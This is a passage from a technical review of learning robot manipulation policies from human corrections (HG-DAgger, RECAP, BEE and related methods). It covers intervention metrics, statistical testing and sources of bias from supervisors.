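With invented values of $p = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$, the chance of eventual success is about 94%, compared with 60% for a single attempt. The calculation assumes no time limit and independent attempts. A policy that always misses the collar on the same side would gain little from trying again.

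Ending the run after a correction keeps the data for later steps cleaner. If the robot continued, it would begin the next step from a situation the policy and the operator had produced together, which may be unlike anything the finished policy will encounter. But ending the run means the team needs more runs to collect corrections for the later steps.

This approach outperformed the best earlier methods with a tenth of the data collection time on three real tasks (hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeout box) and a simulated assembly task. It also outperformed HG-DAgger-style corrections on the real tasks. The more recoveries a trained policy performed during its runs, the more often it succeeded, as one would expect if retrying caused the improvement.

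In Kelly and colleagues' original HG-DAgger procedure, the driver also had to bring the car back to a safe state before returning control. But a car can return to the middle of its lane while still moving forward, so recovery doesn't conflict with progress.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, present RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts, which HG-DAgger discards:

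1. The robot attempts the task, and each run receives a label for success or failure. An operator may take over to correct mistakes, as in HG-DAgger.
2. A separate network, the value function, trains on all the data to predict how far the robot is from completing the task.
3. The computer uses these predictions to estimate whether each recorded action did better or worse than expected. The difference is the action's advantage.
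4. The policy trains on all the actions, with an extra input that indicates whether the advantage was good or bad. To get the better behavior, the robot then runs with this input set to "good".

The advantage of an action at time $t$, measured over the next $N$ steps, is

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $V(o)$ is the predicted total of future rewards from observation $o$. Suppose that each step costs 1 and that the value function expects the robot to need 300 more steps. If it expects another 220 after the robot has taken 50, the advantage is

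$$-50 - 220 + 300 = 30$$

The robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If it still needed 280 steps, the advantage would be −30. (RECAP scales the values to lie between −1 and 0, which doesn't affect the idea.)

HG-DAgger and Sirius leave out the steps just before a takeover. RECAP can use them as examples of bad actions without teaching the policy to repeat them. It can also mark a slow part of a demonstration as bad, so the policy isn't limited to the demonstrator's speed.

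This form of reinforcement learning suits large VLA models because the policy still trains by imitation, with an added label. Many standard reinforcement learning methods need to calculate how likely the policy was to choose a given action, which is difficult for models that generate actions by gradually refining random noise.

The resulting policies made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. These results are for the complete method, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections and how much from the robot's own practice.

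### Corrections as constraints

An operator's corrections may be more consistent for some of a robot's joints than for others. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that when people helped a robot plug in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much for the arm's last joint as for its second. A policy that copies the operator would treat both joints' movements as equally correct.

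BEE, from the robot maker AgiBot, uses the corrections to limit what the policy may do. A fixed VLA model proposes an action, and a small policy adjusts it. Another network, the correction model, learns from the takeovers how a person would change the proposal and how much that change varies for each joint. The adjusted action $a$ must then satisfy

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

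where $D$ is the number of values in the action, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted human correction for value $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the expected variation in that correction, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. Within this limit, the policy can choose whatever reinforcement learning finds most successful.

Suppose an action has only two values, with expected variations of 0.1 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.3. Moving the first value 0.1 away from the human correction gives 0.5, which exceeds the limit, while moving the second the same distance gives only about 0.06. The policy therefore stays close to the operator's correction where people agree and can experiment where they don't. If it exceeds the limit in some situation, training increases the penalty there.

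For each real task, the robot had about 20 recorded episodes of corrections and 70 practice runs. The simulated task had 25 practice runs. Zhao and colleagues then tested each policy in 60 trials:

| Task | Fine-tuned VLA | BEE |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 90.0% |

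The charger and cloth results cover only the final, precise part of each task, so success on the whole task could be lower. On the cloth task, the operator also had to control the robot for 65% of the practice steps.

Copying the corrections lowered the charger policy's success rate from 90% to 63.3%. Zhao and colleagues trained the policy by DAgger from the same VLA model and with the same total number of runs. The operator controlled 7.8% of the steps in those runs.

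That result is a reason for caution when using HG-DAgger on a policy that already works well, but it doesn't mean copying corrections fails on precise tasks in general. In *I3L*, copied corrections raised peg insertion success from 28% to 92%. The charger policy started with far fewer failures to fix and more good behavior to lose. Inconsistent corrections may also have hurt it, which is the assumption behind BEE's design. Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison on only one task, so it can't separate the two explanations.

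HIL-SERL, also tested on the snack and bowl tasks, never succeeded. But it doesn't start from a VLA model, and fewer than 100 runs is very few for learning a long task almost from scratch.

### Correcting without full control

Most of these systems need an operator with special equipment and some practice. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, let people steer a policy by drawing a path or a target point on the camera image, or by giving a rough direction. A small model turns this input into a draft of the next action chunk. The system then mixes the draft $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

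$$z = (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,\epsilon$$

and the robot's usual policy removes the noise, as it would when generating an action by itself. At $\gamma = 0$ the robot follows the draft exactly, and at $\gamma = 1$ the policy ignores it. The value of $\gamma$ rises from one chunk to the next, so the person's influence gradually fades and there is no sudden handback. (The full system uses a refined version of this mixture to make the change smoother.)

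After two or three rounds of training on steered runs, average success on three tasks rose by 15.5%, and people had to steer 1.60 times per run, down from 2.86. After a five-minute introduction, six newcomers got the robot about as far through a bread insertion task as experienced users did, though they had to steer more often.

Steered runs can be jerky or roundabout even when they succeed, so Zou and colleagues kept only those that resembled expert demonstrations and didn't take much longer. On all three tasks, policies trained on 20 filtered runs did better than policies trained on 20 randomly selected successful runs. The method can't yet control hands with several fingers.

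In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) still have the operator take over, but they also ask for the reason, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the recording and the explanation into a short program, with one part that determines when the rule applies and another that calculates how badly an action would break it. If the program doesn't score the robot's behavior before the takeover as worse than the human's correction, the model has to revise the program.

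The VLA model doesn't change. When a rule applies, the model proposes several action chunks, the system predicts how each would move the relevant objects, and the robot carries out the one with the best score. This should help when an object has moved, because the rule concerns the mug and the plate rather than a particular arm movement.

In one simulated test, the robot had to place a mug in a coffee machine with the objects in new positions. The method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while an HG-DAgger baseline reached 28% with several times as many corrections. The simulator helped by predicting the result of each action exactly, which isn't possible on a real robot. On three real-robot tasks, the system used a simpler prediction and completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

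### Where corrections fall short

In Bahety and colleagues' experiments, an HG-DAgger baseline trained on five to eight corrections per simulated task improved when each run started from the same situation as the corrections. It did not improve reliably when the objects were in new positions or the scene was new. *I3L* used far more data, with 100 correction runs per task, so these results mainly show that copying a handful of corrections isn't enough for reliable improvement in new situations.

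Larger experiments don't show whether more corrections would solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues kept the lighting roughly constant, varied the marker's starting position only within the range of the training data, and left larger scene changes to future work. RECAP's laundry folding in a new home is more encouraging, but the corrections don't account for all of that result, because its model was pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.

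Some tasks don't suit the correction procedure, such as rotating the marker in one hand, because rollback can't restore the marker's position. *RaC*'s recoveries have a similar limit, since an operator can pull a hanger out of a shirt but can't put spilled coffee back into a cup. HG-DAgger itself doesn't require returning to an earlier state, so an operator could in principle take over halfway through the rotation. However, they would have to match the robot's grip exactly or risk dropping the marker. Relative finger commands might make such a takeover possible, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try them.

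Several of these results also have a commercial interest behind them. Some members of Zhu's team work for Wuji, which makes the robot hands they used, and their robot writes the word "WUJI". Midea, AgiBot and Physical Intelligence tested their own systems too. *I3L* and *RaC* came from university teams, but they were evaluating their own methods as well.

This can affect which tasks a team selects and how much effort it puts into the competing methods, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. For example, BEE's main competitor had no public code, so Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version. On the charger task, their version succeeded 58.3% of the time with the same amount of data as BEE, and 96.7% with about three times as much.

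## Judging whether a round of corrections worked

After a round of corrections, a team has a new policy and a log of how much help the old one needed. The log can't show how well the new policy works, because nobody has run it yet. In the fourth round of *I3L*, for example, operators were correcting the policy trained after the third. A team therefore has to track the supervisor's work from round to round and also test each new policy running without human help.

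| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success from fixed starts | Whether the new policy can do the task alone | Slow or risky successes, and failures from other starts |
| Takeovers per run | How often the supervisor stepped in | How long they stayed in control |
| Intervention rate | The share of the run under human control | Changes in the length of the runs |
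| Correction length | How much work each rescue took | Late handbacks by a cautious supervisor |
| Supervisor time | The human cost of the round | How much of that time went into watching |
| Damage and near misses | How dangerous the policy is | Accidents that the supervisor prevented |

The intervention rate can fall just because the robot slows down. Six seconds of correction make up 10% of a one-minute run but only 5% of a two-minute run.

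Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give more information per run. A few runs without damage prove little, as with the clean kilometer in the original car test. A team could grade near misses with the four levels of lateness from *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, which range from a minor mistake to a crash.

### Counting takeovers

*I3L* defines the takeover count $K$ and the intervention fraction $F$ of a run as

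$$K = \tilde h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (1-\tilde h_{t-1})\,\tilde h_t \qquad\qquad F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde h_t$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is 1 if the human has control in frame $t$ and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the number of frames in the run, and $M$ is the number of frames in the stages of the task that annotators marked. The product in the first sum is 1 only when a human frame follows a robot frame, so $K$ counts the times control passes to the human. Takeovers shorter than 15 frames don't count, although their frames stay in $M$. Excluding them keeps accidental touches out of the statistics but could also leave out a very quick rescue.

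Suppose a run lasts 30 seconds at 30 frames per second, and the operator takes over for 90, 45 and 10 frames. The third takeover is too short to count, so $K$ is 2 and $F$ is 135/900, or 15%. The other two last 4.5 seconds in total.

Averaged over the eight *I3L* tasks, the number of takeovers per run fell by 63.4% from the first round to the fourth, the intervention fraction by 69.5%, and the time under human control by 72.0%. Time under human control fell more than the number of takeovers, so the average correction also became roughly a quarter shorter.

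An intervention rate averaged over the whole task can hide a problem at one stage. *I3L* divided each run into 50 equal parts and plotted the intervention rate in each. When the robot boxed up books, interventions at the book pickup mostly disappeared, but a peak remained where the robot had to grasp the basket with both grippers.

Other papers use the same words for different quantities. In *Recova* (2026), which adds automatic recovery skills to DAgger, the intervention rate is the share of episodes with any takeover. The 30-second run above would count as 100% by this measure. On a task of drawing a mahjong tile, *Recova*'s rate fell from 7 of 8 episodes to 0 of 7 over four rounds. With so few episodes, the true rate at the end could be as high as 35%. The policy completed only six of the last seven episodes, so an episode without a takeover isn't necessarily a success.

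*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) calculates the share of time steps under human control over the last 20 training episodes. This moving average is easy to read, but it takes 20 episodes to fully reflect a sudden change. *Mulligan* (2026) points out that HIL-SERL and another system published the intervention rate only as a curve, without the number of takeovers or the total time under human control. Readers therefore can't work out how much work the operators did.

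### Testing without help

*I3L*'s simulated fridge task shows how much the starting conditions matter. The team tested each policy on five sets of 50 runs with different random starts. After the third round of HG-DAgger, the same policy succeeded 84%, 90%, 88%, 90% and 58% of the time. Success had risen on the first four sets but fallen from 78% to 58% on the fifth, so anyone who tested only on the fifth set would have concluded that the round did harm.

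Testing the old and new policies from the same starting positions removes one source of luck, but the positions should also be varied enough and resemble those the robot will face in use. *Learning to Fold* (2026), by the winner of a clothes-folding competition, describes collecting corrections mainly from the hardest starting positions. The final round was easier than expected, so part of that effort was wasted.

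A new round can also make a policy worse. With Sirius's weighting, success on *I3L*'s simulated strawberry task was 78.8% after two rounds, 37.6% after three and 78.8% again after four. It is safer to keep the old policy until the new one has passed the same test.

#### What 20 out of 20 supports

Several policies in this field have succeeded in all 20 of their test runs, including *DeMaVLA*'s on skirts and towels. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, its chance of 20 successes in a row is $p^{20}$. The lowest rate that still has a 5% chance of a perfect score is

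$$p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

Twenty successes in 20 trials support a true success rate of at least about 86%, at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* gives 83.2% for the same result because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance that the lower bound is too high.

The calculation assumes independent runs and a single test. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 90% through five rounds, with a 20-run test after each, it would have a nearly even chance of getting at least one perfect score. A team that stops at the first perfect score should therefore test that policy again.

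Comparing two policies takes far more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials per policy. But *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that tests on real robot arms often stop at 10 to 60.

Scoring the robot's progress, for example by counting the stages it completes, can reveal a difference in fewer runs than recording only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 runs with a graded score established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail runs. It also warns that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on the number of objects tested, so twenty runs with one new mug are evidence only about that mug.

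### Has the policy improved, or has the supervisor changed?

*DeMaVLA* treats a falling intervention rate as a practical signal of whether to collect more corrections. The signal works if the supervisor's standards stay the same, but *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) predicts that people will watch less and intervene less as they come to trust a robot.

An experiment by Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Eleven students supervised a simulated robot that fetched objects from shelves, while also keeping a cursor on a moving ball. The robot did not learn. When an obstacle blocked its direct path, it had a fixed 75% chance of success. For these difficult pickups, the researchers estimated the probability that a student would let the robot continue as

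$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.20\,T + 0.40\,G - 2.7)}}$$

where $T$ is the student's trust and $G$ is their engagement in the ball task, both on a scale of roughly 0 to 10. If $G$ is 8 and trust rises from 5 to 9, the chance of an interruption falls from 18% to 9%. The intervention rate would halve although the robot had not improved at all. Becoming more absorbed in the ball task has a similar effect. These numbers come from a small group in a simulation, where a failure cost only points, so they may not carry over to a real robot.

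Supervisors may also lower their standards. Robinson et al. (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, interviewed operators of search-and-rescue robots who moved from closely managing the robots to letting them work alone. They accepted longer completion times in return.

At worst, the supervisor stops watching. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recounts the US investigation of a crash in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian. The investigators identified automation complacency, a form of excessive trust, as a major factor. A driver who has stopped watching records no takeovers, so until something goes wrong, the log looks the same as it would with an excellent policy.

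#### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

Even with a perfectly consistent supervisor, a policy can avoid takeovers and still fail at its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lander whose supervisor steps in only when it descends too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions, the lander stayed away from the ground, so it had few interventions but never landed.

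A low intervention rate is stronger evidence of a good policy when the supervisor corrects smaller mistakes. Only the best policy avoids takeovers if the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, but any policy that doesn't crash avoids them if the supervisor steps in only before crashes. HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy corrections rather than to minimize takeovers, so the policy is less likely to learn ways of avoiding takeovers without performing better. Its intervention rate is still just as hard to interpret.

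A simple check is to mix runs of an old policy into a later session without telling the supervisor which policy is running. If the old policy gets fewer takeovers than it did originally, the supervisor has become less likely to step in. Someone else can also review recordings of runs without takeovers and mark where they would have stepped in.

Total human work may rise even as takeovers fall. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that people may spend the time they save on labeling outcomes, checking the system or approving changes.

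#### Three operators, one task

*I3L* compared three operators with different amounts of experience on the task of hanging a mug. Each supervised 25 runs per round for three rounds. The intervention share is cumulative, so the figure after round 3 includes all 75 runs:

| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 | Rounds 2 and 3 alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% | about 10% |
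| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% | about 13% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% | about 14% |

The last column is calculated as if every round contained the same amount of recorded time. On that assumption, the second operator's rate in the later rounds was close to the other operators' rates, although the cumulative figure still looks much higher.

In the first round, the second operator intervened about twice as much as the others. If all three began with the same policy, that difference came mostly from the operators, so intervention rates from different operators are a poor way to compare policies. It is more encouraging that interventions fell for all three, though the operators' trust in the robot could explain some of the fall. The study tracked interventions and takeover-free runs, but not each operator's success rate in unassisted tests.

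### Equal budgets

Whether corrections beat demonstrations can depend on what a study holds equal. Suppose a team wants 2,000 human labels at 10 time steps per second. Demonstrations supply them in 200 seconds, or 3.3 minutes. With an intervention rate of 10%, the supervisor has to watch 20,000 time steps to collect the same number:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{0.10 \times 10} = 2{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 33 \text{ minutes}$$

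In those 33 minutes, the same person could have recorded 20,000 labels from demonstrations, ignoring reset time. The gap widens as the policy improves. At an intervention rate of 2%, collecting 2,000 labels takes 167 minutes.

| Held equal | Fair when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The question is which labels teach the policy more | Watching, and any corrections the team discards |
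| Human control time | The person can do other work until the robot calls | Watching under a human gate |
| Number of runs | Resets and use of the robot are the main costs | Differences in human work per run |
| Supervisor time | Someone has to watch only to collect the data | The robot's practice without a supervisor |
| Robot time | Robots are scarce, or the policy also practices alone | Human work |

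Zhao and colleagues compared TimelyDAgger with its competitors at the same number of expert actions kept for training, Tang and Zhi reported human control time, and *I3L* compared methods at the same number of runs. All three comparisons are useful, but none shows which method makes the best use of a supervisor's working day. If someone has to supervise the robot anyway, as with a car on public roads, watching takes no extra time, so it is fair to count only the labels or the control time.

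In *EgoRecovery* (2026), operators recorded per hour about 50 episodes with the robot, or about 500 in which a person did the task without it. Comparing equal numbers of episodes would therefore give the robot data ten times as much operator time. When the team matched operator time instead, replacing a moderate share of the robot's recovery data with human recordings improved the policy, but the human recordings could not replace the robot data entirely.

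### Programs in place of people

Experiments with human supervisors are slow, so many papers simulate the supervisor with a program. Some programs take over when the learner's action is too far from an expert's, and others when its recent errors add up to too much. If the program behaves differently from a person, the results may favor the wrong training method.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with three simulated supervisors. The first used the rule from their human study, which predicts a takeover when recent progress is too low. It took over with one probability in that case and a smaller one otherwise, and the team set both from how often people had intervened. The second responded to bad individual actions, and the third took over at random, as often as people did.

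Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and the team ranked the methods by final success. They repeated the comparison with each program and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. With six methods, swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.94. The progress-based supervisor reproduced the human ranking exactly ($\rho = 1.0$), and the other two supervisors matched it less well. The action-based supervisor made HG-DAgger look better than it did with people, while the random one favored HIL-SERL's method.

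If every order were equally likely, a perfect match would have a 1-in-720 chance of happening by coincidence. But two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL, so the order was easier to reproduce than that suggests. Matching the ranking also doesn't mean that the success rates match. This way of measuring progress requires a policy that can already do the task, which a team working on a new task won't have.

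A user study in another setting supports the focus on progress. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people stepped in mainly when a robot stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored. They also struggled to divide their attention between the robot and a second task, a difficulty the progress-based model doesn't represent.

The quality of the simulated corrections also affects the results. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a flawless expert, HG-DAgger was competitive with the reinforcement learning methods, but Q-OIL outperformed it as the corrections got worse. A paper may therefore overstate HG-DAgger's performance if its simulated expert is perfect, or understate it if the expert always steps in late, as in TimelyDAgger's simulations.

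### Finding the fault

When a round fails, the choice of training data is a good first thing to check. *FlowDAgger* (2026) warns that training only on corrections makes a policy fit a handful of situations too closely. The method draws half of each batch from the robot's successful unassisted runs to preserve what already works.

Training only on corrections can also teach the policy to rely on an irrelevant visual cue. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), a robot learned to fold boxes from demonstrations recorded inside a cage and corrections recorded without one. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because the policy could exploit this difference.

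Like Sirius, *RePO-VLA* (2026) advises against copying the moments before a correction. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) tested how such moments affect a small policy that adjusts the actions of a fixed one. Sampling more often from just after each takeover improved the policy, but the success rate fell when the moments just before each takeover were also sampled more often.

That policy also became unstable when the team updated it after every few corrections, and the operator had to make larger and larger adjustments. Updating it once, after 50 corrections, worked better. In *I3L*, four rounds of HG-DAgger beat a single batch of the same size by 10 percentage points on the fridge task and 3.6 on the strawberry task. A residual policy, which also adjusts a fixed one, gained almost nothing from the extra rounds, so the best schedule seems to depend on the kind of policy the team is training.

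A policy that makes a mistake and then recovers isn't always faulty. *RaC* deliberately teaches robots to back away and try again. But making the same avoidable mistake in every run is a problem, and rewinding before each correction, as Zhu and colleagues do, can help.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy oscillates near the usual takeover point | The data contain opposite actions for similar states | Compare the robot's and the human's actions there | Drop the steps before takeovers and agree on one strategy |
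| It makes the same mistake, then recovers | Corrections start too late | See whether they begin by undoing the robot's last movement | Take over earlier, or rewind first |
| It loses old skills | Corrections have too much weight | Repeat the earlier tests stage by stage | Mix in old data and successful unassisted runs |
| Takeovers stay frequent in one place | The stage needs more precision, or the policy lacks an input | Plot interventions by stage and inspect the camera images there | Collect corrections for that stage, or add the missing input |
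| Takeovers fall but test success doesn't rise | The supervisor has become more tolerant or less attentive | Mix in runs of an old policy without saying so | Set clear takeover rules and shorten sessions |
| The policy gets worse when the surroundings change | It relies on a visual difference between datasets | Test it with the old and new backgrounds | Record both kinds of data in the same settings |
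| Corrections get larger each round | Small, frequent updates make training unstable | Compare with one update on all the corrections | Collect a larger batch before retraining |
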